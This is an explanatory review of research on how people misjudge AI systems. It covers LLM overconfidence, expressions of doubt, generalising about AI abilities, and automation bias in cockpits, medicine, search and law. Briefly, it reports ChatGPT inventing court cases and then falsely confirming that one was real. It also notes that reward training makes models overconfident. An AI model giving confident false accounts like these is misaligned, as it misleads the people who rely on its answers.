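Suppose, with invented numbers, that people compare a confident false answer about Schengen insurance with a hesitant true one 100 times. In 20 comparisons they look up the rule and choose the true answer. In the other 80 they judge by style and choose the confident answer 56 times, so overall they choose the false answer 56 times and the true one 44. Training on many such choices could make confident wording more likely on every subject, including those where the model is usually wrong. A preference for longer explanations, which both Steyvers and colleagues and Kim and colleagues cite from earlier research, could similarly make answers longer.

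More direct evidence comes from comparing training methods. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes work by Xie and colleagues, who found that training models to imitate example responses tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training them to maximise a reward produces overconfidence. Rewards can come from automatic marking as well as human preferences, so people's preference for confident answers may be only part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage overconfidence.

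Steyvers and colleagues also suggest an explanation that does not involve human preferences. Once a model has written that the answer is A, the most probable continuation is an argument for A. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a finding that fits this idea. Models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, they assigned a probability near zero when the answer was presented as the user's, but up to 60% when it was presented as their own.

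Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not solve the problem, because its stated confidence can differ from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* examined how six leading models misjudged authors' ages, and for five of them, stated confidence was not a useful guide to correctness. Broader tests are more encouraging than this narrow task. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 leading models, two models beat the human tester on a score that rewards well-judged probabilities. However, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

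### Putting doubt into words

If confident wording misleads readers, an obvious remedy is to make chatbots express doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. In one group, half of these replies began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but".

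| Group | Final answers matching the AI's | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it significantly less and answered more accurately. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. People without the AI did slightly better than any group with it, but this AI was wrong half the time, so they might not do better than people using a more accurate one.

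The researchers added expressions of doubt to replies at random, so the doubt did not indicate which replies were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the questions when the reply expressed doubt and 23% when it did not. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 52% with doubt and 44% without. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. But first-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to leave it out.

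Expressions of doubt should be more useful if they accompany answers that are more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues examined this using explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants had seen these openings regardless of the model's internal confidence, so the team simulated a better system by keeping only the ratings where the opening happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when internal confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65 and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher.

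| Model | ECE, default explanations | ECE, matched wording | AUC, default explanations | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap between readers and models. The team chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data, which would inflate the result, but the average AUC for GPT-3.5 across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65. A follow-up with 81 more people and less formulaic wording gave similar results. But no participant used a chatbot whose expressions of doubt consistently matched its confidence, so the study cannot show whether people would learn to rely on those expressions or start to ignore them.

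Instructing a model to sound unsure can change its answer. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered A to a physics question, but when researchers told it to explain briefly why it was not sure, it concluded that the correct answer was D. Developers also need to know how readers interpret phrases that express uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had people rate how confident answers sounded from 0 to 100, with instructions that gave 60 as the score for an answer with "I believe" and 30 for one with "might have been". Such a scale may not carry over between languages, because Rathi and colleagues found that bilingual people were more likely to disregard expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English.

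Even when matched wording improved readers' judgments of the LLM's answers, it did not improve the readers' own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, people answered after seeing the LLM's choice, and 82% of the time they chose the same answer. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right 39% of the time.

A reader can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with four options and gives option A a 40% chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60%, an average of 20% each. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose A, even if she understands that it is probably wrong.

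The people who answered medical questions for Kim and colleagues could also search the internet. Similarly, a traveller who reads "I'm not sure, but I think insurance is compulsory" can look up the visa rules, and the warning will help her if it prompts her to do so. If she has to decide on the spot, it can only make her less confident in the same answer.

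## Predicting what an AI can do from what it has done

Suppose a chatbot tells the traveller whether she needs insurance, and she looks up the rule and finds the answer was right. She might wonder whether to rely on the chatbot if she misses a flight or loses her passport. To decide, she has to generalise from a task she has seen it do to tasks she hasn't. People routinely judge each other this way, often correctly, because someone who can explain a visa rule can probably also fill in a claim form. But abilities that go together in people may not go together in an AI system.

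### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this kind of inference the "human generalization function". They write it as b(x | x′, f), where f is the model, x′ is a question that a person has seen it answer, x is another question, and b is the probability the person assigns to f answering x correctly. Before the person sees any answers, the belief is b(x | f). If the traveller gives the chatbot a 60% chance of correctly answering a question about a lost passport, and raises this to 75% after seeing its answer about insurance, that answer has changed her belief by 15 percentage points.

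These beliefs matter because people choose which questions to give a model. A model that does at least as well as another on every question can't score lower on a fixed list of questions, but it can have a lower success rate in use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. People who try the first model may see its limits and use it only for arithmetic, but those who see the second solve an advanced problem may assume it can do all maths and give it single-variable problems too.

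If users have 100 questions of each kind, the arithmetic model answers 100 and gets them all right. The calculus model answers 300 and gets 200 right, or 67%. But it gives 100 more correct answers, so its users aren't necessarily worse off. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equally useful, since 200 − 100 = 100. If a wrong answer does more harm, people are better off with the less capable model.

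To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments online, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how an LLM had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. In a pilot that paired questions at random, most pairs did not change respondents' beliefs. The team therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and used more of those in the main survey.

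BERT could predict whether a belief would change with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the LLM's answer was right. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways. BERT predicted that a wrong answer changes people's beliefs more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%). A right answer about a television sitcom does little to raise people's confidence in an LLM's arithmetic, and a right answer to a simple question about colour does little to raise their confidence in its chemistry. A wrong answer to the colour question is more likely to affect that confidence. These patterns seem sensible, and they are evidence against the idea that one good answer convinces people an AI can do anything.

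### When mistakes are costly

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. They scored each question as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the estimated belief that it will be right. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones, and α sets how much the doubt counts. A given α corresponds to a person who uses the model only when their confidence is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The team averaged the scores and rescaled them so that the maximum was 1.

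| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (a small model) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2, largest version | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold, while Alpaca did the opposite. A likely reason is that people see a capable model give more right answers and become more confident in its answers to other questions, including those it will get wrong.

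The reversal is weaker than it looks. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt wrong answers on average. People gave GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's roughly 61%. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The rescaling also hides the benefit of making fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 got 30 questions in 100 wrong and Alpaca 60, people would have far less misplaced confidence in GPT-4 overall, even if they doubted each of its mistakes slightly less.

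### Projecting human difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) argues that people generalise about an AI's abilities through human projection, assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI.

Knowing how hard a problem is helps in judging a person's ability from their answer. Suppose strong maths students get 2% of easy problems wrong and weak students get 20% wrong, while on hard problems they get 60% and 90% wrong. A mistake on an easy problem is then ten times as likely from a weak student as from a strong one, but a mistake on a hard problem is only 1.5 times as likely. A correct answer to a hard problem is four times as likely from a strong student. Easy mistakes and hard successes are therefore the strongest evidence about ability, provided that the same problems are hard for everyone.

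In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person expects a task's difficulty for an AI to be λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (actual difficulty for the AI). λ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the person projects human difficulty onto the AI. At 0, the person judges the AI's difficulties correctly, and at 1, the person assumes they are the same as a human's.

To test this, the researchers gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the percentage of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% of the problems right, and its success was unrelated to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including ones that nearly every adult could solve.

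The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 others to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried ten problems themselves and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had solved each one. They could earn small bonuses for accuracy. On average, those judging ChatGPT gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was about 8 percentage points too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was about 17 points too low.

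Their average prediction was 80%, very close to ChatGPT's actual score. Asking only for an overall score would not have revealed either error.

People's estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty when they were predicting another person's performance as when they were predicting ChatGPT's. But among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope was nearly the same as for ChatGPT. This suggests that people may have pictured ChatGPT as someone who is good at maths.

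Participants also revised their predictions after seeing ChatGPT succeed or fail at another problem. A success raised their confidence by about 13 points more if that problem was 80 percentage points harder for people, and a failure lowered it by about 5 points more if the problem was 70 points easier. Both differences were unwarranted, because how hard a problem was for people was unrelated to how well ChatGPT did.

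Most users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so human performance is a natural first guess, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not conclude that projection is irrational. Users could avoid the error by learning how an AI does on each kind of task separately, but that could take much longer. Projection does less harm the more closely the AI's pattern of success resembles a human one.

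### Morgan and the black box

In a further experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether a human-like presentation encourages projection. Participants chose 60 times whether to give maths problems to people or to an AI, and learned each time whether their pick had succeeded. People solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who should do ten problems of each kind.

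| Final decision | Expected number right out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People for easy problems, AI for hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| People for everything | 10.1 |
| AI for easy problems, people for hard ones | 8.9 |

Fifty-nine participants were introduced to the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Their instructions described Morgan's actions in the active voice. Another 58 participants read about a "black box", in passive sentences that avoided any comparison with a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

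Someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI, assuming that problems harder for people are also harder for the AI, would never divide work between the two. If the AI beat people at hard problems, this person would conclude that it was more capable than people and expect it to beat them at easy problems too. In the black-box group, participants' final beliefs about the AI's performance on easy problems were unrelated to their beliefs about hard ones, as one would expect if they had stopped reasoning this way.

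The black-box description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which might have led them to give it less work of every kind. But adjusting for those expectations hardly changed the difference in how many people gave it everything. The evidence that the description improved decisions is weaker. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants in the black-box group gave everything to the AI, but no more of them made the best choice. The researchers found that many had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. Using the AI for everything in this experiment also lost an average of only 1.2 correct answers in 20.

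### Odd mistakes

People also seem to project their sense of which questions are alike onto AI. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, finds the prepared question closest to the user's and displays its answer. People have checked the answers, so Dewey's typical mistake is to give good advice about something the user didn't ask. If a user asks which car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

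Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real conversations with Dewey, a parenting chatbot. Three contained useful answers and two contained useless ones. For 451 participants, the useless answers reflected misunderstandings that a reasonable person might make. For the other 454, they were equally useless but odder. The odd mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, 39% of those who had seen odd mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, about 6 people who had seen odd mistakes (1.3%) used Dewey, compared with about 15 of the others (3.3%).

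Both groups judged the same chatbot, which usually gave useful answers, so the strange mistakes did not indicate lower overall quality. In *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Raux suggests that developers could give more weight in training to mistakes that damage trust. That might make chatbots' failures easier to anticipate. But if developers removed only the strange mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to notice, and people might trust the chatbot more than its accuracy deserved.

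A more recent experiment found no clear evidence that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the mistakes were on simple diagrams and 25 when on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

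Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, so they could easily see where the tool failed. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI with strange weaknesses if those weaknesses follow a clear pattern. In the Morgan experiment, easy and hard problems came in random order, and participants saw a result only for the option they picked. That may be why so many still misjudged the AI after 60 rounds.

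### Predicting an AI's choices

Many of the decisions people might hand to an AI, such as how much to give to charity, have no correct answer. To delegate them well, people need to know what the AI would choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 people to make nine economic decisions and then predict what GPT-4o would choose, on average, for a human user. For every decision, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

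| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their own preferences. For each extra ten tokens someone gave away in the first decision, they predicted that GPT-4o would give away about 3.5 more. Their choices also correlated with their predictions for a similar problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating earlier answers. In a later experiment, people projected their preferences onto other people to a similar degree, but predicted other people's choices much more accurately. Regular users of AI were no better at predicting GPT-4o's choices.

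This kind of projection could make a better AI more harmful. Suppose someone's usual choice is 1 unit from the ideal, an AI's is 2.1 units away, and the loss is the square of the distance. If projection makes her see only half of the AI's error, she expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.10, from the AI and sticks with her usual choice, which has a loss of 1. If the AI improves to 1.9 units away, she expects a loss of 0.95², or 0.90, and delegates. The true loss is 1.9², or 3.61. He and colleagues prove that such cases are possible, but they did not observe people delegating.

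The size of the error depends on the model, and people's predictions were closer to the choices of two smaller models. Newer systems can still differ sharply from people. In an example from *CogGym* (2026), only two of 11 people thought the number 41 was likely to belong with 15, 39 and 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in every run, because all four numbers are odd. The researchers picked this example for its large gap, so it does not show how often such gaps occur.

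### Overestimated time savings

People can be right about what an AI can do and still misjudge whether using it will help. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medallists. People expected GPT-4o to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. Other people did the tasks with or without it, and the difference was only 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier versions, people with AI were 10 seconds slower.

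Participants predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they expected to need 43 seconds with GPT-4o and needed 86. The error was mostly not about the AI's ability, since GPT-4o can plainly add two numbers. Much of the time went on writing a request and reading the reply. Participants also weren't simply treating the AI like a person, because they expected help from a highly intelligent human to save them far less time.

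Using AI seemed to make the error worse. In another of the team's experiments, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the next ones, compared with 27.7% of people who had done the first two alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. But Yu and colleagues measured this immediately afterwards and studied only tasks that take less than five minutes, so the results may not apply to longer work or lasting habits.

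### Where fluency comes in

None of these experiments isolated the effect of an AI's polished writing. The comparison between Morgan and the black box comes closest, but it changed the name, logo, animation and instructions all at once. Participants learned only whether the AI had solved each problem, so they saw no explanations that might have persuaded them.

The result does suggest that fluency could affect judgments indirectly. A chatbot that converses well may seem more like a person, so people may apply what they know about people to it. They would then be too confident in it on tasks that humans find easy and too doubtful on tasks that humans find hard, at least for an AI like the ChatGPT of 2023.

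The Dewey experiment concerns one part of conversational fluency, whether a reply fits the question. All of Dewey's useless answers came from the same stock of checked advice, so the odd ones were probably as well written as the others. Good prose did not stop people from thinking less of Dewey when its answer was plainly about something else. People also generalise without seeing any fluent conversation, since Vafa and colleagues' respondents saw answers to test questions and Anthis and colleagues' participants saw diagrams.

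### Uneven performance in 2026 models

Researchers often call an AI's uneven pattern of strengths and weaknesses a "jagged frontier". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be very good on average but still hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks but made it worse on others that seemed similar.

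The systems in most of the experiments above are old, but newer ones are still uneven. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks. The scores of the two leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, correlated at only 0.42, so one model's scores explained less than a fifth of the variation in the other's. On 14 tasks they differed by at least 40 percentage points, with Claude ahead on eight and GPT-6 Astra on six. So someone who has learned what one leading model can do may have to relearn this after switching to another.

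The gaps between people and AI are larger on some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on 85 questions on tasks such as counting faces and connected shapes. GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored only 3.5% despite its strength in reasoning and programming. AI is also weak at physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

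Some gaps in AI's abilities close quickly, though. GPT-3 struggled to add three-digit numbers, but later models have helped prove famous theorems, so a person's idea of what AI is bad at can soon be out of date.

How hard a task is for people may now be a somewhat better guide to how hard it is for AI than it was for the ChatGPT of 2023. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on six kinds of task, including vocabulary, maths and mentally rotating shapes. Kinds of task that were harder for children also tended to be harder for the models, and the match was closer for more capable models. But within each kind of task, a question's difficulty for children was only weakly related to its difficulty for the models. In maths, for instance, children did relatively better at addition and worse at fractions.

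Even the best models scored close to chance on mental rotation, but GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every maths question in the analysis right. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people's expectations of AI were too high for easy problems and too low for hard ones. On maths questions like these, the same expectations would be too low for both, by about 10 percentage points on the easiest problems and 35 on the hardest.

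## Automation bias and over-reliance

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, either by acting on its output or by failing to act because it gave none. A traveller who overrates a chatbot can still avoid harm by checking its answers before acting on them.

An error of commission is following wrong advice when better information is at hand. A traveller makes one if she buys insurance because a chatbot wrongly told her the law requires it, even though the official travel advice is open in another tab. An error of omission is missing something because an automated aid did not mention it. Suppose the chatbot's list of what she needs for Spain leaves out the rule that her passport must be valid for three months after she leaves the Schengen area. If she looks no further, the airline may turn her away. The omission is harder to notice than a false statement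 because there is nothing on the screen for her to question.

Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, so it covers only errors of commission. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that it is a behavior, not an attitude. Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but so does wanting to save time. Complacency means checking a system's output too seldom, whether or not the output is wrong at that moment. The ELIZA effect is a belief about how much a program understands. A user who is convinced that a chatbot understands visa law may still look up the rule, and one who thinks of it as a mindless program may copy its answer anyway.

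Not checking a chatbot's answer is sometimes sensible. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of a mistake multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the value of the time and effort a reliable check takes. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time. If the worst outcome is an unnecessary £30 insurance policy, the expected loss is £1.50, which hardly justifies half an hour of research. If it is a ruined £800 holiday, the expected loss is £40, and the same research may be worthwhile. To demonstrate a bias, researchers have to show that people fail to check even when checking takes little time or effort.

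### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report for NASA by Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, describes an experiment in which checking took only a glance. She published the experiment in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

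Half of the students had an automated aid in one corner of the screen that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told everyone that the gauges and map were always right, and warned those with the aid that it was sometimes wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
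| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid did better overall because it was usually right. Compared with students without it, they responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events on which it worked and about 6 fewer of the 12 on which it failed. On average, they gained 0.13 correct responses each time it worked and lost 0.52 each time it failed. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, they would do worse than with no aid once it failed more than about 20% of the time. In practice, they would probably notice so many failures and rely on it less.

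The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though each one contradicted a gauge or map they knew to be accurate. A survey of their beliefs would have suggested that they trusted the aid too little. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

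Pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights described by Aviation Today (2000), pilots received a false engine-fire message, and nearly all of them shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Skitka suggested that people may over-rely on automation because they prefer to save effort, work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer, or tend to defer to authority. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on attention. They argued that people handling several tasks look less often at whatever a dependable aid is monitoring, and each time the aid is right, the habit seems justified. A person may even look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey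 concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, and that telling people to be careful does not prevent them.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. The joystick task needed constant attention, and students with the aid did neglect the gauges. But they followed the target no better than students without it and found the session just as difficult, so it isn't clear what they did with the attention they saved.

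### What conversation might add

The cockpit aid displayed short instructions and could not hold a conversation, so automation bias does not depend on fluency. Some of the largest effects in medicine also come from systems that write almost nothing. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI product suggested a category for each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

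| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Fluent, assured language could make automation bias worse by conveying more confidence than an answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion* treats this as plausible, but none of the studies it identified had tested it directly, and neither did any of the experiments described here. A direct test would give two groups the same advice, mistakes included, one through a chatbot and the other through a plain display, and compare how often each group followed the mistakes.

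The closest evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with a fictional LLM called Theta. Participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers only slightly more often when it gave a prose explanation, so most of the agreement was present without one.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be deference to advice of any kind. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses less accurate whether the doctors thought it came from an AI or from a radiologist.

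Conversation also lets users question the aid, which can help or hurt. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The lawyer needed to check a legal database instead of asking ChatGPT. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a trial in which cardiologists asked an LLM called AMIE about details it had made up, and AMIE corrected itself. The cardiologists had the patients' test results and enough expertise to know what to ask.

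### Searching with an LLM

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested a system that wrote in sentences but did not converse. They asked 90 people to pick, from each of five pairs of cars, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used ordinary web search, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5. The researchers set up the tool to treat every query separately so that it would differ from web search mainly in the form of its answers.

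On the first four choices, the LLM group and the web search group were both right more than 90% of the time. The LLM group took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the web search group. The fifth choice included the Toyota 4Runner, whose cargo space the LLM often got wrong. On that choice, accuracy was 93% with web search and 47% with the LLM.

Of the 51 people in the LLM group, 27 received a wrong answer. None of them tried another query, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 never saw the mistake, because they happened to word or divide up their queries in ways that produced correct figures. Afterwards, people in both groups rated their tools as similarly reliable, so most of those who received wrong answers probably never knew.

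### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even though they know more about medicine than car buyers know about cars. In the trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

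Doctors who were given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The recommendations were flawed in only half of the cases, so the loss in those cases would be about 28 points if performance in the other half was unaffected.

However, every doctor in the trial was offered AI advice, so some of the gap could come from correct advice helping the second group, as well as wrong advice harming the first. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did include a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

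A doctor may also agree with a wrong suggestion without having relied on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. In some consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it listened and generated diagnoses that the doctor could not see.

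When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if not. Around 70% of the agreement would have occurred anyway, presumably because the same symptoms pointed to the same wrong diagnosis. The remaining 17 percentage points are a better estimate of over-reliance, but the study was small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

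The assistant was still useful on balance. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they used it and 62.3% when they did not. This comparison favors the assistant because the doctors working without it could not consult any reference material. One member of the research team also works for the company that makes the assistant.

A doctor's experience seems to affect both the benefits and the risks of using an LLM. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that LLM suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. In the cardiology trial, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They usually caught them, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors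 overall. So specialists can supervise an LLM effectively, at least when its mistakes are rare and the specialists have records to check its responses against.

### Good advice that goes unused

Under-reliance, rejecting an AI's output when it is right, can hurt performance as much as over-reliance. The usual example is a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it. By the figures in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those doctors scored about 14 points lower than GPT-4 alone, roughly the same loss that planted errors caused in the Pakistan study.

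Some of the doctors may have rejected correct advice. Others may have asked poor questions and never received it, which is a different problem.

Both problems seem to have affected members of the public in an Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When given the scenarios directly, the LLMs identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used their usual sources.

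Some users left out details the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user did not include it in their answer. These users got little from a capable model, and not because they followed it blindly, so a model's score on a medical test is a poor guide to how well its users will do. The LLMs in this trial are now old, but results with a better model would still depend on what users typed and which of its suggestions they noticed.

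### Invented cases in court

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* made an error of commission that a quick search would have prevented. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who maintains a public database of such cases. The database lists legal decisions about filings in which generative AI made up material, usually citations.

The database grew from 149 cases on 9 June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI reported 2,184 cases as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

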